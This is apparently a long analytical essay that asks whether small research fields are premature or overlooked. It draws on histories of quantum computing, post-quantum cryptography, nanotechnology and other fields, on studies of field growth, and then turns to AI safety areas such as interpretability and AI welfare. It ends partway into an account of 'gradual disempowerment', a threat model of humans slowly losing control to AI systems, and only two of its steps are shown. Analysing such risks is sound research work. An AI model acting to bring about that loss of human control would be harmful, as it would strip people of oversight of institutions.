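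Before Sputnik, exobiology was mostly premature. For a year or two afterwards it was neglected, because the contamination question was urgent and workable but hardly any biologists were considering it. The field then grew quickly because NASA funded it. By 1963, NASA had become a significant funder of US life science, according to Voytek, Billings and Gronstal (2010), in *Astrobiology*. This growth didn't show that the field's central question had become workable, just as the earlier lack of interest hadn't shown that all its questions were premature.

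### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A quantum computer would use *qubits*, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1981 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that ordinary computers are badly suited to simulating quantum systems. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so describing 300 qubits takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum machine might avoid this problem. Paul Benioff had already shown that a computer could in principle run on quantum mechanics, and in 1985 David Deutsch gave a precise definition of a general-purpose quantum computer.

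Nobody could build a quantum computer, and it wasn't clear what one would be good for besides simulating physics. Theorists could still prove things about it, because the theory of quantum mechanics was already well tested. A few found contrived problems that a quantum computer would solve faster than an ordinary one.

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found one that mattered. Much of the world's encryption relied on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number N. Shor's algorithm reduces this to finding the length of a repeating pattern:

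1. Choose a number a that shares no factor with N.
2. Find the period r, the smallest number for which aʳ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N.
3. If r is even, calculate the greatest common divisors of N with a^(r/2) − 1 and with a^(r/2) + 1. Unless a^(r/2) + 1 is a multiple of N, these are factors of N.

With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders of the powers of 7 are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat, so r is 4. Since 7² is 49, the last step uses 48 and 50, whose greatest common divisors with 15 are 3 and 5. For large numbers, an ordinary computer has no known fast way to do the second step, finding r. A quantum computer can evaluate the powers for many exponents in combination and make the results interfere, so that measuring them is likely to reveal the period. Its running time grows only as a modest power of the number of digits in N.

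In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment judge that quantum computing became self-sustaining in 1996, meaning that it could survive without a few particular people or funders. By then the US government had announced funding, and experimenters had built a first quantum logic gate. Snodin thinks the field had too little research and money to be self-sustaining in 1993.

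The most persistent critic was Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. An ordinary computer constantly corrects small errors by pushing each signal back towards 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a continuous range of combinations of 0 and 1, so Landauer expected small errors to accumulate until they ruined the calculation. He suggested that papers on quantum computing should carry a warning that the proposal ignored noise and manufacturing errors and probably wouldn't work. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who were experimenting on single atoms and photons in Paris, published "Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?" in *Physics Today*. They thought that a qubit's interaction with its surroundings would destroy its state far too quickly for a large calculation, and that correcting the errors would be impractical.

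Error correction answered Landauer's objection. Many physicists had thought it impossible for quantum computers, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one usually disturbs it. In 1995 Shor showed how to avoid both obstacles. In a simplified version, an experimenter spreads one qubit over three, turning a combination of 0 and 1 into the same combination of 000 and 111. She then measures only whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If the first two disagree and the last two agree, the first has flipped, and she flips it back. She never learns whether the stored value is 0 or 1, so the combination survives. This also handles Landauer's continuous errors, because a qubit that has drifted slightly is in a combination of "not flipped" and "flipped", and the measurement forces it into one or the other. Shor's full code used nine qubits so that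 it could also correct a second kind of quantum error.

Within about two years several groups had proved that this can work even when the correcting operations are themselves faulty, as long as errors are rarer than some threshold. If each operation fails with probability p and the threshold is t, then k layers of correction reduce the failure rate to roughly

t × (p/t)^(2ᵏ)

With a threshold of 1% and an error rate of 0.1%, three layers bring the failure rate down to about one in ten billion. With an error rate of 2%, each extra layer raises the failure rate.

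These proofs answered Landauer's objection in principle, but Haroche and Raimond's practical objection took much longer to answer. In 2024, 28 years after "Dream or Nightmare?", Google reported a chip on which the error rate of a stored qubit roughly halved with each move to a larger code, as the theory predicts below the threshold. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption in everyday use.

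Building a quantum computer was premature in the 1980s. The theory was at least partly neglected, because finding Shor's algorithm took no equipment and Deutsch had defined the machine nine years earlier. Error correction also suggests neglect, since the first code came about a year after the algorithm gave people a reason to care about noise. But someone considering the field in 1988 could not have known that a useful algorithm existed, and a few more theorists might have found only more contrived examples.

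### Post-quantum cryptography

Shor's algorithm also meant that cryptographers had to replace the public-key encryption that protects web traffic, bank transfers and software updates before anyone built a quantum computer that could break it. *Post-quantum cryptography* is the design of methods that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks from quantum ones.

Cryptographers had a reason to start before quantum computers could break existing encryption, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years and replacing the encryption takes y years, people are already too late if x + y is greater than the number of years until the machine arrives. For example, if data must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes eight years and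 the machine is fifteen years away, they should have started three years ago.

Cryptographers could ask precise questions because they knew how the attack worked. Shor's algorithm finds hidden periods, so it breaks methods that depend on factoring or a related problem, the discrete logarithm. It gives no fast way to break methods built on other problems. One such method, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978, before quantum computing, relies on the difficulty of decoding a scrambled error-correcting code. Other researchers used *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location seems to be hard even for a quantum computer.

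A second quantum algorithm, which Lov Grover found in 1996, speeds up the search for a secret key. It reduces the 2ⁿ guesses for an n-bit key to about 2^(n/2), so a 128-bit key would give only about 64 bits of protection. Cryptographers can respond by doubling the key's length.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition in 2016 for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers. Researchers submitted 82 proposals, 69 of which met the entry requirements, and then spent years trying to break each other's work. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke an encryption candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack used a quantum computer. The researchers had no quantum machine to test against, but the designs also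 had to withstand ordinary computers, so attacks like these could still expose bad ones.

NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on secret keys and two for digital signatures. In March 2025 it chose another method for key agreement, based on error-correcting codes rather than lattices, as a backup, because nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted what looked like a fast quantum algorithm for some of these problems, and other researchers found a fatal error in it about a week later. The claim was alarming, but researchers could check it quickly even though no existing machine could run the algorithm.

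Migration to post-quantum cryptography is uneven in 2026. The internet company Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key agreement. People have been slower to replace digital signatures, partly because the new ones are much larger. The smallest signatures in NIST's main standard are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Most official deadlines are also still ahead. The US National Security Agency wants new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from 2027, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has asked organisations to finish by 2035. Meanwhile, estimates of the number of qubits needed for an attack have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit key would take 20 million imperfect qubits, and in 2025 Gidney reduced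 this to under a million.

Post-quantum cryptography was small until the mid-2000s, and its first dedicated workshop was only in 2006. At least after 1994, it was more neglected than premature, since the quantum attack was public, McEliece's method was available and researchers could do the remaining work without a quantum computer. But those who stayed away weren't necessarily wrong, because in 2000 a large quantum computer looked very distant, and earlier standards might have included methods that were later broken.

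### Molecular and DNA nanotechnology

Drexler proposed *molecular nanotechnology* in the 1980s. He imagined tiny machines called assemblers that would bring molecules together in exactly the right position to react, and so build almost any stable structure atom by atom. No one had an assembler or the tools to make one. Researchers could calculate how parts such as molecular gears and bearings would behave, but couldn't make most of them to check.

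In a short technical paper in 1981, Drexler suggested designing proteins as a first step, but he became known for a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). In it he promised enormous benefits and warned of machines that could copy themselves out of control. His detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He thought a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and its fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed out that ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already build precise structures without them. Smalley replied in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 that enzymes and ribosomes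 work in water and can't make materials like steel or silicon, and he accused Drexler of frightening children.

Each had a point, since the ribosome shows that molecular machines can assemble other molecules precisely, but not that they can make almost anything. Neither man could propose an experiment that would have settled the matter soon. The nearest results fell far short of an assembler. In 1999, for example, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such manufacturing systems, and recommended experiments to connect the theory with practice.

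Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, suggests that advocates of molecular nanotechnology may have stunted the field's growth. They courted the public before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of chemists, whose skills and funding they needed. The publicity annoyed chemists, who kept them out. When the US government wrote its national nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, Drexler was largely absent, and most of the money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much any of this mattered, since doubts about whether assemblers are possible could explain the slow growth by themselves.

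DNA nanotechnology began more quietly at about the same time. Ned Seeman, a crystallographer, wanted to arrange proteins in regular grids to work out their structure with X-rays. In the early 1980s he realised that DNA could form the scaffolding. Its four units pair up in a fixed way, so he could design strands that would stick together only where he wanted. Ordinary DNA is a line, but his strands met at a four-armed junction, which could connect in more than one direction.

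The scaffolding Seeman wanted didn't exist either, but he could make a small piece of it from DNA and check whether it had the right shape. In 1991 he and Junghuei Chen reported a cube with edges of DNA. In 1998 he and colleagues, including the computer scientist Erik Winfree, made flat crystals from DNA tiles. None of this was practically useful. Snodin and Kinniment describe Seeman as a lone champion who "plugged away for 20 years" until the tools for making and examining DNA structures were good enough. They date the field's independence to 2001, when several groups were active. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape with about 200 short ones, and many more laboratories joined the field.

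Seeman's field had questions to work on, but it was small because they were hard. Extra laboratories in 1985 would probably have found some of his structures sooner, though they would also have had to wait for cheaper synthetic DNA and better microscopes. The central aim of molecular nanotechnology was premature and still is, but one of its early questions, how to design new proteins, was workable or nearly so. Biochemists learned to do this over the following decades, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. They mostly didn't think of themselves as Drexler's successors, so a headcount of molecular nanotechnologists would have missed them.

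Seeman was trying to do something much easier than Drexler was, so the comparison doesn't show that Drexler should have behaved like him. If Drexler had been quieter, he might have had fewer followers and no more results.

Cryonics is another field whose advocates clashed with scientists in a neighboring field. Since the 1960s, its practitioners have stored people at very low temperatures after death, hoping that future doctors can revive them. By Muehlhauser's count, they had preserved only about 250 people. His account of the conflict comes from a cryonicist, who may be biased. According to that account, cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, called cryonicists frauds, changed the rules of their professional society to exclude them, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

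Reviving a person is still premature, and nobody can say when that will change, but researchers can already work on preserving single organs and test the results by transplanting them. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota reported that rat kidneys worked again after up to 100 days in a glass-like frozen state. The cryobiologists' hostility can't have made revival much less feasible, but it may have discouraged organ research by people who feared that colleagues would take them for cryonicists.

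### What the researchers had instead

The early researchers in these fields had very different substitutes for the thing they wanted to study:

| Field | Substitute for the object | What researchers could settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exobiology | Stand-ins (microbes on Earth) and instruments | How to sterilise a spacecraft, and whether a detector responds to microbes |
| Quantum computing | Theorems about a precisely defined machine | What the machine could compute, and how rare its errors must be |
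| Post-quantum cryptography | A known attack algorithm | Which encryption methods the attack breaks |
| DNA nanotechnology | Small pieces of the planned structure | Which shapes the strands form |
| Molecular nanotechnology | A forecast, supported by calculations | Little about whether anyone can build an assembler |
| Cryonics | A forecast, with animal organs as partial stand-ins | Whether an organ still works after storage |

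Theorems were so useful in quantum computing because physicists already trusted the theory behind them. Anyone who accepted quantum mechanics had to accept that Deutsch's machine, if someone built it, could run Shor's algorithm. Drexler's calculations also used accepted physics, but his conclusions depended on long chains of reactions that nobody had carried out, and one unworkable step could make a whole chain fail.

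A stand-in is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real object. A sterilisation team can study microbes from Florida because those are the ones it has to kill, but the same microbes may be a poor guide to life on Mars. Viking's designers could confirm that their detectors responded to microbes without foreseeing how Martian soil would react.

The early Friendly AI theorists were in a weaker position than the cryptographers, although both were preparing for a machine that didn't exist. The cryptographers knew which algorithm the machine would run and could check whether a given method resisted it. The theorists began with a forecast, and when they later had theorems, no accepted theory connected these to the AI systems that people would build.

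## What do studies of many fields show about when a field can start?

A few well-chosen histories can't show how often a field is held up by the lack of a tool or a concept, and how often only by a lack of people. Some researchers have compared larger numbers of fields, and others have searched millions of papers for ideas that scientists took up late.

### Ten technology fields

Snodin, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Megan Kinniment compared ten academic fields that each set out to develop a technology. The fields were quantum computing, DNA nanotechnology, molecular nanotechnology, AI, fusion power, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, lab-grown meat, genetic circuits (genes that biologists design to switch one another on and off) and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to reverse ageing.

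For each field and each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether 29 factors were present. For example, "early prototypes exist" means someone had built a device that performed at least part of the technology's function. "Risk tolerant funding" means more than about $2 million a year in today's money from funders who accept that the work may fail. They also chose an origin year, when someone first deliberately worked on the technology, and the year the field became self-sustaining. They counted a field as self-sustaining once many groups were seeking money for the work, several kinds of funders were providing it, and researchers agreed on the main problems.

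Eight of the fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years (median 18). Genetic circuits took the shortest time and lab-grown meat the longest, from the 1950s until a televised tasting of a prototype burger in 2013. Molecular nanotechnology and the ageing programme had still not become self-sustaining when Snodin wrote, one after 31 years and the other after 40.

These figures show how many fields were still dependent on a few people or funders at each age, and what happened to them:

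| Years since the origin year | Fields not yet self-sustaining | How many of these became self-sustaining later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 |

At least in this sample, we can therefore infer almost nothing about a field's prospects from ten years of struggle, and even twenty years is normal. The wait can be longer still if measured from when someone first had the idea. When a reader asked about the dates for lab-grown meat, Snodin explained that the years are counted from when somebody starts work on the technology, not from when somebody thinks of it. If nobody works on an idea for fifty years because the tools to try it don't exist, those years aren't counted.

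In all eight successful fields, researchers built the first prototypes between the origin year and the year the field became self-sustaining. In five of them, relevant advances in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before that year. A prestigious advocate, public appeal and special attention from governments didn't seem necessary.

The two unsuccessful fields had no prototypes, and both had met pushback from mainstream scientists. None of the eight successful fields had either problem in the year it became self-sustaining. A lack of prototypes suggests that a field is premature, while pushback might keep people out of a workable one. Because both unsuccessful fields had both problems, the data can't separate these explanations. The pushback may also have been a response to the lack of prototypes or to publicity, since it tended slightly to appear as a field acquired the other factors.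 Lack of money is a less likely explanation, because both fields had risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more.

The history of RNA vaccines shows that a stalled field can look less promising than it is. According to Snodin and Kinniment, progress stopped in the mid-1990s because injected RNA had deadly side effects in animals, and the field came to seem not worth funding. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman kept working on the problem for about a decade, and in 2005 they published a way to avoid the extreme inflammation. A funder in 2000 had good reason to call the area premature, even though two scientists were already working on the problem that had stalled it.

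Snodin is cautious about these findings. He and Kinniment gathered most of the data from Wikipedia and web searches, usually in 10 to 20 hours per field, and often recorded a factor as absent if they found no evidence of it. The same person recorded a field's factors and judged when it became self-sustaining, and may have been drawn to years when several factors appeared at once. The link between the number of factors and a field's success held when Snodin dropped three fields at random or shifted the dates by a few years. But those checks can't correct for how the pair chose the fields, since they favoured large ones and had trouble finding any that had made some progress and then failed. They probably knew of the two unsuccessful fields through effective altruists and futurists, who may be especially drawn to ambitious technologies that other scientists dislike. Snodin therefore recommends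 starting from what the data show "for these 10 technology fields", and thinking carefully before applying it to others.

### New tools

*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of more than 350 major fields and finds that they consistently began with a new method or tool. Microscopes, spectrometers, X-ray devices and new statistical techniques each made more than ten fields possible. Krauss found no such consistent link to particular theories, large teams, extra funding or luck. He concludes that how fast scientists open new fields depends mainly on how fast they create new tools. If so, most areas are premature until someone develops the right tool.

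A sample of major fields could hardly have led to any other conclusion. Scientists in every established field use some method, so a historian who looks for the method that made the field possible will nearly always find one. About a quarter of Krauss's fields, such as X-ray crystallography and econometrics, are themselves methods, so they couldn't have existed before the method did. To test whether tools decide when fields begin, we would also need to look at questions that people asked before they had a tool and tools that were available but unused, neither of which produces a major field.

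The finding is still useful as a claim that a new field needs a tool, though not that a tool is enough to start one. A funder who can't name the tool a new area would use has reason to worry. But a tool can exist for decades before anyone in a given subject uses it. For example, Krauss credits randomised controlled trials with starting experimental economics. Medical researchers were running such trials in the 1940s, but development economists adopted them on a large scale only from the 1990s. Someone counting the development economists who ran trials in 1975 would have found almost none, even though the method was already available.

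Tools can also help a field by bringing people together. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied networks of co-authors and found that fields form when shared concepts and techniques let ideas spread widely. Most authors then join one connected network. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found the same change in many fields, identified by grouping more than 189,000 articles by content. This fits Gerson's view that a seemingly premature discovery may only need the right groups to meet. But the network would look much the same if the groups already knew of each other and had nothing to collaborate on until the technique arrived.

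### Papers that waited decades

Papers are easier to count than fields. In 2004 Anthony van Raan gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that get little or no attention for years and then a great deal. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) connects the idea to Stent's work on premature discovery. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, had written about such papers in 1980. *Forsaking your own* (2025) shows that Garfield's 1980 article was itself a sleeping beauty, since its citations rose only after about 26 years, and then modestly.

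Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the delay for 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's number of citations in its first year to the number in its peak year. If ℓₜ is the height of the line in year t and cₜ is the actual number of citations, the score is

B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), over every year up to the peak

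If nobody cites a paper for 20 years and it then peaks at 40 citations in a year, the line rises by two citations a year. The yearly gaps of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 38 add up to a score of 380, which would be among the thousand highest. About 1% of papers scored 33 or more. A paper would score about 33 if nobody cited it for ten years and it then got seven or eight citations in one year. The scores form a continuous range, with no natural cutoff between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers.

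Some of the highest-scoring papers look premature. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way to make graphite oxide. Citations took off in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene, a single layer of graphite, and wanted ways to produce it. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned in 1935 whether quantum mechanics was complete. Citations to their paper took off in 1994, although Einstein was already well known when it was published. Ke and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring physics papers fell into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic had similar citation histories. If scientists had simply overlooked good papers one at a time, they would probably have rediscovered them at more scattered dates.

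Other evidence is at least as consistent with papers being overlooked as with their being premature. For about 80% of the thousand top papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In 1977, for example, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a karate club that split in two. The paper attracted little notice until 2002, when Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used the club to test a method for finding communities in networks. Someone in another discipline may have been able to use some of these papers years earlier, although most of the people who needed Zachary's data weren't studying networks yet.

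Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether scientists used an idea. A 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances stick to surfaces has the highest score, and its citations rose sharply in 2002. But his equation had been in chemistry textbooks for decades, so chemists had been using his work without citing the original paper.

Chance can produce some delays too. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose references partly at random, and one of the simulated papers goes almost unnoticed for ten years before becoming widely cited. But chance poorly explains the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, whereas one real paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

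*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that the chance of a late revival falls steeply the longer a paper goes with almost no citations. The length of time matters less for papers that receive a few citations each year. A research area isn't a paper, but the pattern suggests that a funder should worry more about an area that has been almost inactive for twenty years than about one where work has been slow but steady over that time.

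### The cost of changing subject

Even when a question is workable, the scientists who could answer it usually have other work. The economist Kyle Myers used grant competitions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to draw them to a new topic. In each competition, the agency set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers knew how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work, how much money was on offer and whether the scientist applied. From this he inferred how much extra money made up for a less familiar topic.

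Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that it would take roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change their research by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. He measured the change by how much the new project would differ from the scientist's earlier work, and changes of this size are common. The exact figure depends on the model and the size of the change. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, in which a "qualitatively small" change required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

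The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that larger budgets attracted more applicants, but that a researcher's similarity to the topic mattered much more. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

This is the best evidence that a workable area can stay small even if it carries no stigma. A funder who offers a modest grant and gets no applications may have learned only that the grant was too small to get scientists to change topics. Myers also noted that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change their labs' focus.

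But scientists may also stay away from an unfamiliar topic because they can't see what they would do there, and applications alone don't show whether this or the difficulty of switching keeps them away. Myers therefore also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the topic the NIH had chosen, so there was work to do on at least some of these topics. Both effects faded after four to five years, so an area that grows because of targeted grants may shrink again when the grants end, even if there was work to do in it.

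Switching fields may be worthwhile. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue grants for it. The evidence that researchers write lower-impact papers when they move far from their earlier work is also open to question. A reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) thought that the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result.

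Myers's dollar figures shouldn't be applied directly to other subjects, because he studied established biomedical scientists, many of whom run laboratories with specialised staff and equipment. A doctoral student choosing a first topic, or a mathematician who needs only paper, has much less to give up.

### The fields that are missing

The ten technology fields come closest to providing a base rate, but they include only fields that someone remembered. Of the five that were not self-sustaining after 20 years, three (60%) succeeded later. Other fields may have begun, stayed small and disappeared without anyone writing their history. Nobody knows how many did, but if there were twenty, then 25 fields were not self-sustaining after 20 years, and only three of them (12%) succeeded later.

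This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that lasted, and it also affects the citation studies. Ke and colleagues left out 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in their database because nobody had cited them, and *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) also excludes uncited papers when it uses a similar measure. Most of the uncited papers were probably recent or unimportant. Some may contain an idea that needs a tool that doesn't exist yet, but they look the same as the rest until somebody uses them. Areas in which nobody has published don't appear in any of these databases.

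Myers's data are least affected by this problem, because they include scientists who saw an opportunity and turned it down. But NIH officials had already judged the topics on offer worth funding, so the sample probably contains few premature ones.

The missing fields matter most for the Bayes calculation, which requires the chance that a workable area stays small and the chance that a premature one does. Three of the eight successful technology fields (38%) took more than 20 years to become self-sustaining. That is close to the 30% assumed earlier for a workable area with free entry, but some of the three may have been premature for much of that time. There is no usable figure for premature areas, because those that never became workable are the most likely to have vanished. To estimate one, someone would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every topic on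 which a funder invited proposals in 1980, and find out what happened to each topic.

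## Which of today's small AI safety areas look overlooked, and which look premature?

Nobody can yet check what will become of the areas that are small today, but four questions help to place them:

- How many people work in the area, and since when?
- Which of its questions could somebody answer now?
- If some questions are out of reach, do researchers lack an object, a tool or a concept?
- If the area grew, what set off the growth?

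The headcounts are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical research. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader noticed that the author had consistently raised old estimates, and suspected that the current ones were also too low. The other main source is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), whose compilers spent about two hours on each topic.

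### Mechanistic interpretability as a comparison

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network computes internally, instead of only studying its outputs. Almost nobody did this for the sake of safety around 2015. A commenter on the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* recalls at most 30 people doing any research on existential risk from AI in 2015. By 2025, the ten groups that the analysis classes under interpretability had 122 full-time staff in total. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people are reverse-engineering networks.

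A crude tool existed before there was much to use it on. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in Montreal showed how to find the image that most activates a chosen part of a network, by starting with random pixels and repeatedly changing each one slightly in the direction that raised the activity. Networks that were good at recognising everyday objects in photographs arrived in 2012, and in 2015 Google engineers, including Christopher Olah, applied a similar method to one of them. Funding for dedicated groups came last. All ten date from 2021 or later, and six of them from 2024, although Olah's employers had paid him to do this kind of work in the meantime.

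In 2015 the study of image networks was overlooked. The networks and the method were public, so a student with a good graphics card could have started. The same work on large language models was premature, because none existed until a few years later.

Researchers can now answer some specific questions about language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that stood for Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. But their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

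Nobody has reverse-engineered a whole large model, and some interpretability researchers have stopped aiming for it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into simpler parts, did worse than a basic classifier at spotting harmful requests. The team gave the tool a lower priority. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has a separate entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which uses lightweight tools on specific safety problems without attempting a complete account of the model. The growth of interpretability doesn't prove that its most ambitious question is workable. Fashion may have contributed to that growth, since the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named interpretability among the directions that most excited them.

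### AI welfare

People who study AI welfare ask whether an AI system could be a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, and how to treat one that might be. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future. They gave two arguments. The first is that consciousness is enough to make something a moral patient, and some near-future system may have the features that produce consciousness. The second is that robust agency, roughly the ability to form and pursue goals in a sophisticated way, is enough, and some near-future system may have it. A reader can doubt either the moral claim or the factual claim in each argument.

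No good headcount exists for research on digital minds, and Arb Research leaves AI rights out of its review. *Digital Minds in 2025* (2025) gives an idea of the scale when it mentions a workshop for about 30 key thinkers in Berkeley in early 2025. Later that year, three funders set up the Digital Sentience Consortium to pay for research fellowships, career changes and applied projects. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports that by early 2026 three training programmes offered places in the subject and researchers had formed two new organisations. 80,000 Hours ranks the moral status of digital minds as a top emerging challenge but says the field is "not very developed". Nearly all of this money came after models could hold a convincing conversation.

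Research on **whether a model is conscious** still looks premature, mainly because researchers lack a concept they need. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* describes a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers to look for a computational correlate of consciousness, the counterpart of the brain activity that accompanies awareness in people. He cautions that any correlate general enough to cover all systems is far more speculative than what scientists know about humans. Researchers who studied blindsight could ask their patients what they saw, but a language model's claims or denials of feeling are poor evidence, because the model has learned from a large amount of human writing about experience and its developers also train it in how to talk about itself.

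Researchers can already study **what a model prefers**. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what models say they like with what they do when they move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation. The experimenters also added costs and rewards to see whether the choices changed. Stated preferences often matched behaviour, though more so in some models than in others. Models also answered a questionnaire about their own wellbeing, and their answers generally changed when the experimenters altered the prompts in ways that should not have mattered. These shifts suggest that the models may not have a stable view of their own wellbeing, and the experimenters were unsure whether they had measured welfare at all.

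Anthropic has run similar tests since 2025. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, it let the model choose between tasks, and the model tended to avoid harmful ones. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so the model would probably have made these choices whether or not it had any welfare.

Companies can also decide **what they should do** without knowing whether AI systems are conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. In August 2025 Anthropic let some models end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models after retiring them. Both measures require few resources, and a company can find out whether they inconvenience users.

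Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attacked AI welfare research in August 2025, but sources differ on what he called "both premature, and frankly dangerous". AI News' *Microsoft AI chief says it's dangerous to study AI consciousness* (2025) reports that he meant the study of AI welfare, while SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that he meant giving AI human rights. In his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), the phrase comes just after he describes model welfare as the view that people have a duty of moral consideration towards any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. This suggests that he objected mainly to the principle, though he clearly didn't welcome research that supports it.

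His reason is that he expects many people to come to believe that AI systems are conscious, and then to demand rights and even citizenship for them. He also expects such beliefs to feed delusions, dependence and political division. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) dismissed debates about whether AI can truly be conscious as a distraction, because the illusion is what matters in the near term. He may be right about the danger, but "premature" here means that it is too early to act on the idea, not that nobody could answer the questions.

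His own proposal depends on some of the same research. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as wanting AI that minimises "markers of consciousness" and never claims to suffer. To remove those markers, developers have to find out what they are, how training produces them and which ones persuade users.

Larissa Schiavo, who works on AI welfare, replied that people can pursue model welfare and safety at the same time, according to AI News' *Industry Reacts to Microsoft’s Warning on ‘Seemingly Conscious AI’*. *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI post* objects to Suleyman's remark that "some academics" were exploring the subject, because a leading AI company was exploring it too. Suleyman later co-wrote a paper on the same risk, and *Microsoft AI CEO’s “Seemingly Conscious AI Risk”* complains that the paper didn't disclose a conflict of interest, since welfare protections could cost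 Microsoft a great deal. The request for disclosure is fair, but the complaint is a weak argument about the science, because Anthropic would face the same costs and it funds the research.

Questions about preferences and company procedure were therefore overlooked, but not for long, because before about 2022 there were no models worth asking.

### Gradual disempowerment

Most stories about losing control of AI involve a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a slower process that needs no plot by any AI:

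1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they can't run without human work. A government that lives on income tax needs a productive population.
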